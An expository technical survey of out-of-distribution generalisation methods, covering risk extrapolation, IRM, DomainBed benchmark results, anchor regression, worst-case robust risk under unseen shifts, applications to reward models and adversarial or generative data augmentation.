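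The type of model can matter as much as the objective. In a simulation with three environments, Freni and colleagues measured each method's distance from the true worst-case solution. The error was 2.25 for random forests trained to minimize the highest risk across environments and 6.97 for ordinary random forests. It was 11.88 for a neural network trained with group DRO, which has the same objective as the first method.

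Unequal noise can do more than shift an average, because it can make REx choose an effect of the target over its cause. In the model with X₁ and X₂, let a be the weight on X₁ and b the weight on X₂. The risk is

(a + b − 1)²σ₁² + (b − 1)²σ_Y² + b²σ₂²,

where σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂² are the noise variances of X₁, Y and X₂. If only σ₂² differs between environments, equal risks require b = 0, and the lowest risk is then at a = 1, which is the causal rule. If only σ_Y² differs, equal risks require b = 1. The best value of a is then zero, so the predictor ignores the cause and copies the effect.

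For example, suppose X₁ is exposure to a pollutant, Y is the severity of a disease and X₂ is a test result. Unmeasured causes of the disease may vary more in one city than in another, which makes exposure a less accurate predictor of severity there. The test has the same measurement error in both cities, so a predictor that uses only the test result has equal risks in both. It also predicts severity well until something changes the test results without changing the disease.

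Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariance with an example that has this defect. The noise in X₁ and the noise in Y both have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The causal rule has risks of 10 and 20, while copying X₂ gives a risk of 1 in both. REx therefore selects copying X₂, which fails completely when someone sets X₂ to a million by hand.

Krueger and colleagues tested this on larger models of the same kind and measured the average squared error in the learned weights. When the noise in the effects varied between environments, REx's error was at most 0.008, close to IRM's. When the noise in the target varied, REx did much worse. With all variables visible, its error on the non-causal weights was 19.15, against 0.10 for IRM. In a version that scrambled the inputs together, its error on the causal weights was 7.76, against 0.04 for IRM. IRM has an advantage here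 because it allows the noise in the target to change.

They also tried subtracting the target's variance from each environment's risk, but this did not solve the problem and made some good results worse. The example from Arjovsky and colleagues suggests why. The target's variance is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, including the part that X₁ explains, so the causal rule's adjusted risks are −10 and −20, which are still unequal. Subtracting only the noise variance would make them equal, but estimating it requires the causal relation that the method is meant to find.

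Comparing regrets does not favor the causal rule either. The best predictor within each environment also uses X₂, so the causal rule's regrets are about 9.1 and 19.0, while copying X₂ has regrets below 0.1 in both. Regret corrects for noise that no available predictor can remove, but here the spurious feature X₂ can remove most of the noise.

### Results on DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed benchmark to compare domain generalisation methods under the same rules. Each method trains a model on all but one of a data set's environments, and the model is scored on the one left out. Each environment is left out in turn, and the benchmark reports the average score. Among its data sets, PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and OfficeHome has 65 kinds of object in four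 visual styles.

Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on the four data sets that required the least compute and chose its settings using held-out data from the training environments only. The accuracies below are averages over three splits of the data.

| Method | ColoredMNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
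| V-REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

Averaged over the four data sets, ordinary training and V-REx differ by less than 0.1 points. The reported margins of error for both methods are about half a point on the three photographic data sets, so even the largest difference, on OfficeHome, is weak evidence that either method is better.

The ColoredMNIST figure is the most surprising, because V-REx had reached 68.7% on the original version of this task. DomainBed's score averages over three test environments, only one of which reverses the relation between colour and label. A model that scored 73% in each of the two easier ones and 10% in the reversed one would average 52%, so the result is what one would expect if V-REx still used colour.

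How developers choose the settings can explain this. Each value of β produces a different model, and developers usually keep the one that is most accurate on held-out data from the training environments. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, a model that predicts from colour scores 85% on such data, while one that predicts from shape scores at most 75%. Developers who choose this way therefore discard every setting at which the penalty has worked. The same thing happens within a single training run if they keep the version with the best validation score, because that version comes from before the penalty took effect.

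A developer could instead hold out a whole training environment for validation. With only two environments, this leaves one to train on, so there is no variance between risks to penalise.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* includes an earlier experiment in its appendix, which suggests how much the choice of settings affects V-REx's advantage over ordinary training. On VLCS, with settings tuned on the test environments, V-REx scored 73.3% and ordinary training 71.6%. On PACS, with the same settings and no further tuning, the scores were 71.1% and 70.6%, so the gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.5. Both experiments used an older and weaker network than DomainBed does, so only the gaps are comparable with DomainBed's results.

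DomainBed's results are consistent with two explanations. The penalty may have nothing useful to remove from photographs and sketches, or it may help only at settings that nobody can identify from training data. Either way, a developer who has only training data gains nothing from the penalty on average.

Later work has not overturned these findings. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives VLCS results for ten methods with settings chosen on the training environments. They all lie between 76.7% and 78.8%, with ordinary training at 77.5%. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) studies which saved version of a model to keep, using 540 DomainBed runs of five methods, including V-REx,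 with 51 saved versions per run.

Some newer methods score above ordinary training. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Fishr, which makes the variance of the gradients similar across environments, reaches 85.5% on PACS, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training and 81.1% for IRM. An advantage of this size may depend on how much of the network the method can train. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of two to four points over its baselines when the main part of the network stays frozen. When the whole network was trainable in a test on PACS, its method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM.

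The camera-trap results of Eastwood and colleagues are a more favourable case. Their related quantile method used 243 training cameras to estimate how risks vary, whereas a DomainBed model usually has three training environments.

### Control tasks with a planned shift

V-REx did better than both IRM and ordinary training on two simulated control tasks, in which an agent learns to make a two-legged figure walk or a finger spin an object. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent a noisy version of the simulation's true state, along with one or two exact state variables multiplied by a factor η. η was 1 and 2 in the training environments and 3 in the test.

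The agent also learned to predict its next three rewards. The appended variables predict these rewards better than the noisy state does because they are copied before the noise is added, but their relation to the reward changes with η. A predictor that relies on them has to estimate η, and its estimate becomes less accurate at η = 3.

This experiment avoids DomainBed's selection problem. The experimenters tuned the strength and timing of the penalty on a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, and kept those settings for the other two. They averaged ten runs per task. Randomness in the simulation makes some situations noisier than others, which should favour IRM, but V-REx still did better.

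However, the experimenters designed the shift themselves, and it is ideal for extrapolation because a single number changes from 1 to 2 in training and continues to 3 in the test. They also had a related task with the same kind of shift to tune on. A developer with a similar sandbox could use V-REx this way if the real shift resembles the one in the sandbox.

### Domain generalisation as a repeated game

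The usual theory describes a single-round game in which the developer chooses a predictor and an adversary then chooses the worst environment from an allowed set. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) first points out that the worst case always lies at a corner of the allowed set, as the closed form of MM-REx implies. The adversary therefore needs to consider only one extrapolated environment per training environment, rather than infinitely many. With two training environments and λ_min = −1, the corners are the weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2).

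They then study a game with many rounds. In each round the developer chooses a predictor, the adversary chooses the weights, and the developer incurs the resulting risk and may retrain. They measure success by regret over time, which is the developer's total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. This differs from the regret of Freni and colleagues. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the developer's average loss approaches that of the best fixed predictor.

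For mixtures inside the convex hull, every strategy's worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to log T. Ordinary training, which in the game means retraining on all environments seen so far with equal weights, achieves this rate. The proof assumes strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point and curve upwards everywhere, so it does not directly apply to neural networks.

Negative weights make the game harder because the combined loss may no longer be convex. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to translate a well-known hard problem into the game, that of finding the largest group of points in a network with no two connected. They choose two convex losses whose difference encodes the network, so an efficient strategy with slowly growing regret would approximately solve the problem. This proves the NP-hardness result mentioned earlier, which holds even if the adversary must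 fix the whole sequence in advance.

Regret must grow at least in proportion to √T against an adversary who fixes the sequence in advance. A noisy variant of ordinary training adds a random term to the sum of past losses before minimising it, and achieves this rate if it can solve the non-convex problem in each round. Ignoring constants, the average regret after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.001 for mixtures and 0.01 for extrapolation. So extrapolation is much harder to compute than mixtures, but it does not need vastly more environments.

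If the adversary can respond to each predictor, no strategy guarantees that average regret vanishes in the extrapolation game. The proof uses a predictor with a single parameter. When the parameter is small, the adversary chooses a combination for which a large one would have done better, and when it is large, the adversary chooses a loss that is high for large values. One of these cases requires a negative combined loss. Squared error cannot be negative in any real environment, so part of this result comes from the impossible distributions that negative weights allow.

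These results are evidence against using REx by default. Without further assumptions about how environments change, no method has a better worst-case rate of regret than ordinary training or its noisy variant. But low regret guarantees only that average performance is close to that of the best fixed predictor.

In Colored MNIST, a rule can have the lower total error over many rounds and still fail badly in one environment. Suppose 999 rounds resemble the training environments and one reverses the colours. A rule based on colour accumulates a total error of about 151, compared with 250 for a rule based on shape, even though the colour rule is wrong 90% of the time in the reversed environment. The colour rule remains the better choice in hindsight until reversed environments make up more than 13% of the rounds.

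Rosenfeld and colleagues accept this limit. They write that the single-round game suits safety-critical uses, where even a small mistake may be fatal, and that their own game is meant to supplement it. They argue for averages on the grounds that real shifts are rarely adversarial. A developer who expects ordinary variation and can retrain often has good reason to use ordinary training. If even one failure would be unacceptable, the developer needs a guarantee about the worst environment and may have to accept a higher average loss to get it.

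### How completely the penalty removes a spurious feature

A finite V-REx penalty can leave a model partly reliant on a spurious feature, as happened with the rule that mixed colour and shape. Wang, He and Cui (2026) analyse this in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* using Landau theory from physics. Landau theory describes how a magnet gains or loses its magnetisation near a critical temperature, using only the first few terms of an expansion of its energy. They treat the training objective as the energy and the model's reliance on a feature as the magnetisation.

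In their simplest model, the reliance s is the product of two weights, as in a network with two layers. Training also applies weight decay, a penalty of strength μ on the square of each weight. With a V-REx penalty of strength β, the reliance that remains after training is approximately

|s| = (|a| − μ) / (m + βγ),

if |a| is larger than μ, and zero otherwise. Here a measures how well the feature predicts the target, m measures how steeply the loss rises with excessive reliance, and γ measures how much the feature's usefulness varies between environments.

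The penalty strength appears only in the denominator, so a stronger penalty shrinks the reliance but never brings it to zero. With a = 0.5, μ = 0.2, m = 2.25 and γ = 1, the reliance is 0.133 without a penalty, 0.024 at β = 10 and 0.003 at β = 100. The penalty grows with s², which scales as the fourth power of the weights when both are equally small, while the feature's predictive benefit grows with the second power. The penalty is therefore too weak near zero to counter that benefit.

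Some other penalties do grow quadratically, such as one that makes the average value of the features the same in all environments. With the same numbers, a penalty of this type removes the feature completely once the penalty strength exceeds 1.05.

Wang, He and Cui tested these predictions in simple two-weight models, in small neural networks and on a task built from MNIST. V-REx gradually reduced the spurious feature, as predicted. Group DRO left a constant amount of it, and IRM sometimes dropped it suddenly at high penalty strengths. Performance in new environments improved only when the stable features survived the penalty. These were controlled experiments with known features, and they do not show how a developer would find the right penalty strength in practice.

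The residual weight matters more for a proxy than for a passive classifier. A weight of 0.003 barely affects the prediction while the feature stays within its usual range, but if something pushes the feature to a million, the prediction moves by about 3,000.

The formula also assumes that the environments are equally hard for a model that ignores the feature. If they are not, the expansion contains an extra term that grows with the square of the weights, and its sign depends on whether the feature is more useful in the harder or the easier environment. Suppose two environments have risks of 1.0 and 2.0 without the spurious feature, and using it lowers them to 0.9 and 1.5. The gap between the risks falls from 1.0 to 0.6, so the variance penalty rewards the model for using the feature. If the feature were more useful in the easier environment, the same term would help remove it.

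## What if the new shift has no counterpart in training?

A new environment can lie outside the convex hull because it extends a difference already seen between the training environments, or because it contains a change that none of them shows. Suppose one group of annotators compares answers that average 100 words, and another compares answers that average 200. Answers of 500 words are then a larger shift in a seen direction. Suppose also that 10% of the answers in both groups cite sources, and that citations have the same relation to the annotators' preferences in both. A new environment where 90% of the answers cite sources is then a shift in an unseen direction.

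Risk extrapolation helps only with the first kind. MM-REx considers affine combinations of the training environments, and every such combination has the same share of answers with citations. With weights of 2 and −1, for example, the share is 2 × 10% − 10% = 10%. A lower λ_min allows more extreme weights, but they still sum to one, so the share stays at 10%. Risk extrapolation could cover the reversed colours in Colored MNIST only because the two training environments already differed in how often colour matched the label.

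### A guarantee for larger shifts in seen directions

V-REx and MM-REx leave open how large a shift a given penalty covers. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, answer this question for linear models. An anchor is an observed variable that influences the other variables without being influenced by them, such as the hospital or laboratory batch that a measurement came from. Anchor regression splits each prediction error into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder. If the anchor is simply the environment's label, the first part is the average error in that environment. The method then minimises

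average squared remainder + γ × average squared part predicted by the anchor.

With γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises predictors that are systematically too high in some environments and too low in others. This penalty depends on the average error in each environment, where positive and negative errors cancel, whereas REx compares the size of the errors between environments. Unequal noise, which can distort REx's results, therefore doesn't affect the penalty as long as the noise averages to zero in each environment.

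Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model where the anchor shifts the other variables, this objective equals the worst expected squared error over a set of new shifts. The set contains shifts in the same directions as those the anchor caused in the training data, up to √γ times as large.

One of their examples has a hidden variable H that raises both the input X and the target Y. The anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, X equals A + H plus noise, and Y equals X + 2H plus noise. H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but ordinary least squares gives 1.67, because a high X is also a sign of a high H. If a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift t, a predictor with coefficient b has the risk

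(1 − b)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1.

Anchor regression with γ = 5 chooses b = 9/7, or about 1.29. The formula gives these risks:

| Shift t | Least squares (1.67) | Anchor regression (1.29) | Causal coefficient (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

The guarantee for γ = 5 extends to shifts of √5, or about 2.24, and no other coefficient has a lower worst-case risk over that range. But the risk on data like the training data is higher, 4.10 instead of 3.67. Beyond a shift of about 3.46, the causal coefficient is better.

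When the shift is in a direction seen in training, the lowest worst-case risk that any coefficient can reach in this example is 1 + 4(γ + 1)/(γ + 2). This risk is 3.67 for γ = 1 and 4.43 for γ = 5, and it approaches but never exceeds 5 as γ grows.

If the anchor also directly influences the target or the hidden variable, the guarantee covers shifts in those too. In such cases the causal coefficient can be a poor choice. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable in a second example, the causal coefficient had a higher risk than ordinary least squares at every size of shift. A larger γ extends the guarantee to larger shifts, but not to shifts in new directions, so they advise choosing an anchor that matches the kind of robustness wanted, such as location for a predictor that has to work in new places.

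### What the training data leave undecided

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method can do when the new shift includes unseen directions. In their model, the inputs and the target in each environment follow

X = A + η and Y = β*ᵀX + ξ.

The term β*ᵀX is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the true weights β* are the same in every environment. Only the shift A changes between environments, in its average or its spread. One training environment, the reference, has no shift. The noise terms η and ξ keep the same distribution, but they may be correlated because a hidden variable influences both. This hidden confounding means an ordinary regression may not recover β*.

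The directions in which A varies across the training environments make up the seen subspace. One can learn β* along these directions by comparing the average product of X and Y in a shifted environment with the same average in the reference. The noise contributes equally to both averages, so their difference depends only on the shift and on β*. In a direction without any shift, there is no difference to measure. The gaps between the training risks also depend only on the predictor's errors along seen directions, so in this model a variance penalty like that of V-REx does not penalize errors along unseen ones.

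Suppose citations are a single feature that has variance 1.2 and never shifts in training, and answer quality rises by 0.5 points with each unit of citations. Citations may really improve answers by 0.5 points per unit. They may instead improve answers by 1 point, with half the benefit hidden because weaker writers use them more often. Or they may make answers worse by 1 point but seem helpful because mostly skilled writers include them. With suitable amounts of confounding, all three cases produce the same averages, variances and correlations in every training environment. Kostin and colleagues call such cases observationally equivalent.

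A predictor's robust risk is its highest risk over all the shifts a developer wants to allow for. This risk depends on β*, so when the shifts include unseen directions, the training data determine only a range for the robust risk. Kostin and colleagues therefore define the worst-case robust risk, which is the highest robust risk over every β* consistent with the training data. They assume a known upper bound on the length of β*, because the worst-case robust risk would otherwise be infinite.

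### The penalty for an unseen direction

Kostin and colleagues prove that the worst-case robust risk is the sum of three terms. The first is the risk in the reference environment, and the second is a penalty for errors along seen directions, much like the one in anchor regression. The third covers the unseen directions:

γ′(C + w)².

Here γ′ is the largest mean squared shift in the unseen directions, so doubling the size of the shift quadruples γ′. C is an upper bound on the length of the part of β* that the data do not identify, and w is the size of the predictor's weight on the unseen directions. If a developer assumes β* has length at most 1.25, and the data identify a part with length 0.75, then C = √(1.25² − 0.75²) = 1.

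The formula comes from moving a single unseen feature by a distance t. The prediction changes by wt, and the target changes by the feature's true effect times t. The error is largest when the true effect has the greatest possible size, C, and the opposite sign to w. The prediction and target then move apart by (C + w)t.

With C = 1 and w = 0.5, γ′ = 4 gives a penalty of 4 × 1.5² = 9. A predictor that ignores the feature (w = 0) has a penalty of 4. In the citation example, using the feature lowers the ordinary risk by 1.2 × 0.5² = 0.3 but raises the penalty by 1.25γ′, so ignoring the feature is better than keeping the full weight once γ′ exceeds 0.24. That corresponds to a shift of about 0.49, less than half the feature's ordinary standard deviation.

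A developer can also reduce the weight without removing it. The next table shows how much each choice raises the worst-case risk above the lowest ordinary risk.

| γ′ | Full weight of 0.5 | No weight | Best weight | Increase with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
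| 4 | 9.00 | 4.30 | 0 | 4.30 |

The best weight reaches zero at γ′ = 0.6 and stays there, whereas a finite V-REx penalty can leave a small nonzero weight. Expanding (C + w)² gives a term 2Cw, which is proportional to the weight and so still matters when the weight is tiny.

Kostin and colleagues say that a predictor abstains in the unseen directions when it puts no weight on them and predicts only from the other directions. They prove that abstaining is optimal for every unseen shift above a certain size. This threshold is higher when the unseen directions were more useful in training, and lower when C is larger.

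Even a predictor that abstains has a penalty of C²γ′, because the target itself moves when the feature does and there is no way to tell from the training data which way it will move. The best achievable risk therefore grows at least in proportion to γ′, whereas in seen directions it levels off. Ordinary least squares and anchor regression do worse than this minimum because they generally keep some weight on the unseen directions. In the citation example, the risk of a predictor that keeps its weight of 0.5 grows 2.25 times as fast as that of one that abstains. Kostin and colleagues find that when a shift is entirely in unseen directions, anchor regression's risk grows at the same rate as that of ordinary least squares.

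They illustrated this with simulated data that had 15 inputs and six seen directions. As shifts in the seen directions grew, the risks of anchor regression and their own predictor stayed almost flat, while the risk of least squares rose steadily. When they added shifts in two unseen directions, all three risks rose steadily, but their predictor's rose much more slowly than the other two. They deliberately used the least favourable β* that the training data allowed, so the gaps are worst-case rather than typical.

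### Predicting gene activity under new interventions

Kostin and colleagues also tested the methods on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Some cells were undisturbed, and in others experimenters had suppressed one gene (a knockdown). The methods had to predict the activity of 28 target genes, each from the activity of the three genes most strongly correlated with it. For each target, the training data combined 10,691 undisturbed cells with 20 cells in which one of the three input genes was suppressed.

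The test sets mixed new cells with the same knockdown as in training and cells in which one of the other two input genes was suppressed. Cells with these unseen knockdowns made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of a test set. Kostin and colleagues also varied the strength of the shift by starting with the cells closest to the undisturbed average and gradually including more distant ones. They averaged the results over the 28 targets and the three possible training knockdowns.

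When the test sets contained no unseen knockdowns, anchor regression and a related method called DRIG had the lowest errors. DRIG minimises the reference risk plus γ times the average amount by which the other environments' risks exceed it. This objective is an affine combination of training risks, as in MM-REx, but with weights fixed in advance. Once the test sets included unseen knockdowns, both methods did worse than ordinary least squares. The predictor that minimises the worst-case robust risk did best, and its advantage grew with the share of unseen knockdowns. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger.

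The setup favoured this predictor in one respect, because the predictor assumed strong shifts in every direction among three known inputs and the test shifts came from those inputs. Anchor regression and DRIG used γ = 50 throughout, which protects heavily against the one knockdown in training. Anchor regression with γ = 1 is the same as ordinary least squares, so a smaller γ would have narrowed the gap between those two methods.

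In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for both methods. They predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others, training on undisturbed cells and up to ten knockdowns, each of a different one of these ten genes. They tested on knockdowns of 50 other genes, chosen because a model fitted only to undisturbed cells did worst on them. The table gives the mean squared error in the worst of the 50 test environments, averaged over 20 draws of the training data.

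| Training knockdowns | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 |

The two experiments may not conflict, because knocking down a new gene need not move the inputs in a new direction. Suppressing an outside gene may change the nine inputs in much the same way as some mixture of the ten training knockdowns did. Kostin and colleagues trained with a single knockdown and tested on direct interventions on the other inputs, which are more likely to move the inputs in new directions. The choice of settings also matters, because Yang and colleagues report each method at the setting that did best on the test environments, which a developer could not have known beforehand.

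### Nonlinear predictors

The guarantees for anchor regression and DRIG require linear models. Yang and colleagues note that DRIG's objective can also train a neural network, but its robustness theorem does not cover that case. Their own method works for nonlinear predictors and needs only one training environment.

The method assumes that the target equals a causal function of some inputs plus noise, and that the noise is independent of that function's value. The causal predictor's average squared error is then the same whether its prediction is high or low. The method creates synthetic environments by giving more weight to training examples with certain predicted values, and it penalises a predictor whose risk differs between these environments. REx also penalises differences in risk, but this method makes its environments from a single data set.

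For a finite penalty, Yang and colleagues prove robustness only to reweightings of this kind, which change how common different inputs are but not the relation between input and target. Protection against other shifts depends on whether the method finds the causal function, which requires a further condition that the training data generally cannot confirm. For example, if the inputs and the target are jointly normally distributed, ordinary regression satisfies the equal-risk requirement perfectly even when it is not causal. This agrees with the analysis by Kostin and colleagues, whose equivalent cases share the same averages, variances and correlations. These fully determine a normal distribution, but data that are not normal contain additional information, which Yang and colleagues use.

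One experiment tested a small neural network on simulated data in which both inputs mixed a cause of the target with an effect of it. After training, the experiment changed how the effect arises in three ways that had no counterpart in the training data. The causal function had a mean squared error of about 1 in every case.

| Training | No shift | Worst of the three shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 5.01 |
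| With a penalty of 5,000 | 1.46 | 2.30 |

The penalty more than halved the worst error but nearly tripled the error without a shift. A penalty of 10,000 gave larger errors in both cases, and Yang and colleagues have no rule for choosing the penalty's strength from training data. On the gene data, where all predictors were linear, their method reached a worst-case error of 0.741 without any training knockdowns, compared with 1.113 for least squares. The 0.741 again depends on choosing the penalty with hindsight.

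These results show that a developer can sometimes replace missing environments with assumptions about how the data arise. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) describes another example, Meixide and Insua's generative invariance method. It uses assumptions from linear algebra to identify causal parameters and adapt predictions to unseen domains, without requiring the developer to specify the new shift. If such assumptions are wrong, they may not protect against the shift, and data from a single training environment may not reveal the problem.

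### Implications for a reward model

None of these experiments involved a reward model, so applying their results to one is an inference. The argument about what we can't learn from the data is the most likely to carry over. If citations never vary independently of an answer's other qualities, we can't tell from preference data whether adding citations makes an answer better.

If a reward model abstained, adding citations would leave the score unchanged, so a policy would gain nothing by adding them. The score would still not reflect any real change in quality that citations bring, which corresponds to the C²γ′ that remains in the penalty.

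However, abstaining in every unseen direction is rarely practical. If ten environments differ only in their averages, they reveal at most nine directions. A reward model with a linear score on 4,000 features would have at least 3,991 unseen directions, and ignoring them all would leave it with little basis for judging answers. Developers would have to decide which new directions are plausible and how far a shift might go. They would also need a value for C, which bounds the part of β* that, by definition, cannot be estimated from the training data.

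The linear setting also leaves several steps unproved. Kostin and colleagues use squared error on a numerical target, while reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers. Their model also excludes changes in the mechanism that generates the target. More fundamentally, a neural network has no fixed set of directions. Adding a citation may change its internal features in one way for a medical question and in another for a poem, so it is unclear when a direction counts as seen in training. Kostin and colleagues expect their results to extend to cases where a few underlying variables shift linearly and a nonlinear map connects them to the inputs, but they have not proved this.

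They also suggest using the worst-case analysis to decide which data to collect next. For a given predictor, one can compute the β* that would harm it most, then choose the intervention that would reduce this worst case. Developers of a reward model could, for example, ask annotators to compare human-written or generated answers that differ only in their citations. The developers could then estimate the effect of citations instead of guessing an upper bound.

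## How are new domains generated for a predictor?

Generating new data can prepare a predictor for a shift in a direction that none of its training environments shows. Risk extrapolation cannot do this, because it only reweights existing examples. But each generated example needs a target, and most methods copy it from the original. If a program adds snow to a photograph of a dog, for example, the new picture keeps the label "dog". This assumes that the change doesn't affect the target, which is safe for dogs and snow but less safe for a reward model. If a program adds citations to an answer and keeps the old score, it teaches the reward model that citations don't matter, even though nobody has checked whether they do.

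Most of the research concerns images. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers altered training images by gradient search or trained small generators on them. Recent methods mostly use text prompts to specify changes for a large image generator pretrained on web images.

### Searching for hard examples

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, start from a single training environment with distribution P₀. They look for the predictor θ with the lowest worst-case risk over all distributions P within a distance ρ of P₀:

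minimise over θ the maximum of E_P[ℓ(θ; X, Y)], where D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ.

Unlike the mixtures that group DRO covers, this set includes images that appear in no training environment.

The distance D is a Wasserstein distance, the lowest average penalty for turning one distribution into another by moving examples. The penalty for a move is half the squared distance between the network's last hidden layer outputs before and after it. Volpi and colleagues measure distance in these features because a large change in pixels can leave the content the same. Colouring a grey digit alters nearly every pixel, but a good network should represent the digit much as before. Moving an example to a different label has an infinite penalty, so the set allows only changes to the inputs.

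Searching over all these distributions is intractable, so the method replaces the limit ρ with a price γ. For each training image x₀ with label y, it looks for the image x that maximises

ℓ(θ; x, y) − γ · c(x, x₀),

where c is the cost of the move. When γ is large, the best move in feature space is roughly the gradient of the loss divided by γ, so halving the price doubles the change.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the network trains on the current data for a fixed number of steps. In the second, the method copies images from the data and changes their pixels by gradient ascent on the expression above, which makes them harder for the current network. It then adds the altered images to the data under their original labels. After K rounds, the network trains on the whole collection.

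To test this, Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 images from MNIST, the handwritten digits used to make Colored MNIST, and evaluated on four other digit collections. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, MNIST-M blends MNIST digits with patches of colour, SYN contains computer-generated digits, and USPS contains handwritten digits similar to MNIST's. The table gives accuracies for γ = 1.

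| Test set | Ordinary training | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

Four rounds improved accuracy on the three unfamiliar collections, though the network still misread two thirds of the house numbers. Accuracy fell slightly on USPS, which Volpi and colleagues explain is so similar to MNIST that a search for the worst case never reaches it. A rival method that trained on unlabelled images from the test collection was clearly more accurate on USPS and slightly more accurate on MNIST-M, but less accurate on SYN.

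The choice of γ made little difference, which is useful because nobody can tune it for an unknown domain. Across eleven values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴, accuracy on SVHN after four rounds stayed between 30.4% and 34.6%. This may mean that the fixed limit of 15 ascent steps, rather than γ, often determined how far the images moved. Volpi and colleagues also trained several networks with different values of γ and, for each test image, used the most confident network.

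Their second experiment used simulated street scenes, in which the network has to label every pixel as road, car, building and so on. It trained on 900 images from one place under one condition, with a single round of augmentation, and faced five conditions in each of two other places. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area. Averaging the published scores over the ten test conditions gives these results for four of the training sets:

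| Training scenes | Ordinary training | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, night | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| Highway, dawn | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| New York-like city, night | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| New York-like city, spring | 20.2 | 17.9 |

A network trained only on night scenes is biased toward dark images, and the search for hard examples counteracts this. But after training on spring scenes in the New York-like city, the augmented network did worse in nine of the ten test conditions. Without test data, a developer could not have told whether the augmentation would help or hurt.

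### Training a generator

Gradient search alters each image separately and often subtly. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation* that such changes are too slight to represent real differences between domains, such as a new font or painting style. They instead train a network to add a visible pattern to each image. The network's loss is the error of a label classifier minus the error of a domain classifier, so it learns changes that leave a digit recognisable but disguise which dataset the digit came from.

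In a second paper from the same year, *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* (2020), Zhou, Yang and colleagues measure the distance between domains directly and push the generated domains away from the source domains. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive Domain Expansion Network for Single Domain Generalization*, use similar terms but start from a single environment. Both methods balance four aims:

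| Aim | Novel domains (2020) | Progressive expansion (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the label | A classifier trained beforehand must still recognise the original class | The classifier in training must still recognise the original class |
| Keep the structure | The same generator must be able to turn the new image back into the original | A second generator must be able to turn the new image back into the original |
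| Be new | The generated images must be far from the source images in Wasserstein distance | The classifier's internal representation of the new image must differ from that of the original |
| Be varied | The generated domains must be far from each other | Two random inputs to the generator must produce different images |

The novel-domain method was tested on four digit collections by training on three and measuring accuracy on the fourth, with each left out in turn. It raised average accuracy from 73.7% with ordinary training to 78.1%. Without the terms that protect the label and the structure, the generated images lost their content, and accuracy was only 73.9%. A generator that only translated images between the existing collections reached 73.8%. The method therefore needed both new domains and generated images that kept their labels. The gain was 3.3 points on PACS and only 0.9 on OfficeHome,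 where the differences between domains are smaller.

Li, Gao and colleagues add their generators one at a time. After each generator learns a new domain, they add its images to the training data and retrain the classifier. The next generator has to find changes that confuse the improved classifier. They call the two loss terms that preserve the label and structure "safety" and the two that encourage new and varied images "effectiveness".

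With 20 generators, Li, Gao and colleagues' network averaged 74.8% accuracy on the four collections of digits that Volpi and colleagues had used, compared with 54.6% for the gradient search and 49.3% for ordinary training. Accuracy rose as they added generators and then levelled off, whereas a rival form of adversarial augmentation did best after three rounds and then got worse. Li, Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that their images are safer. However, they compared different numbers of generators and loss weights by their accuracy on the test collections, so tuning may explain part of their lead.

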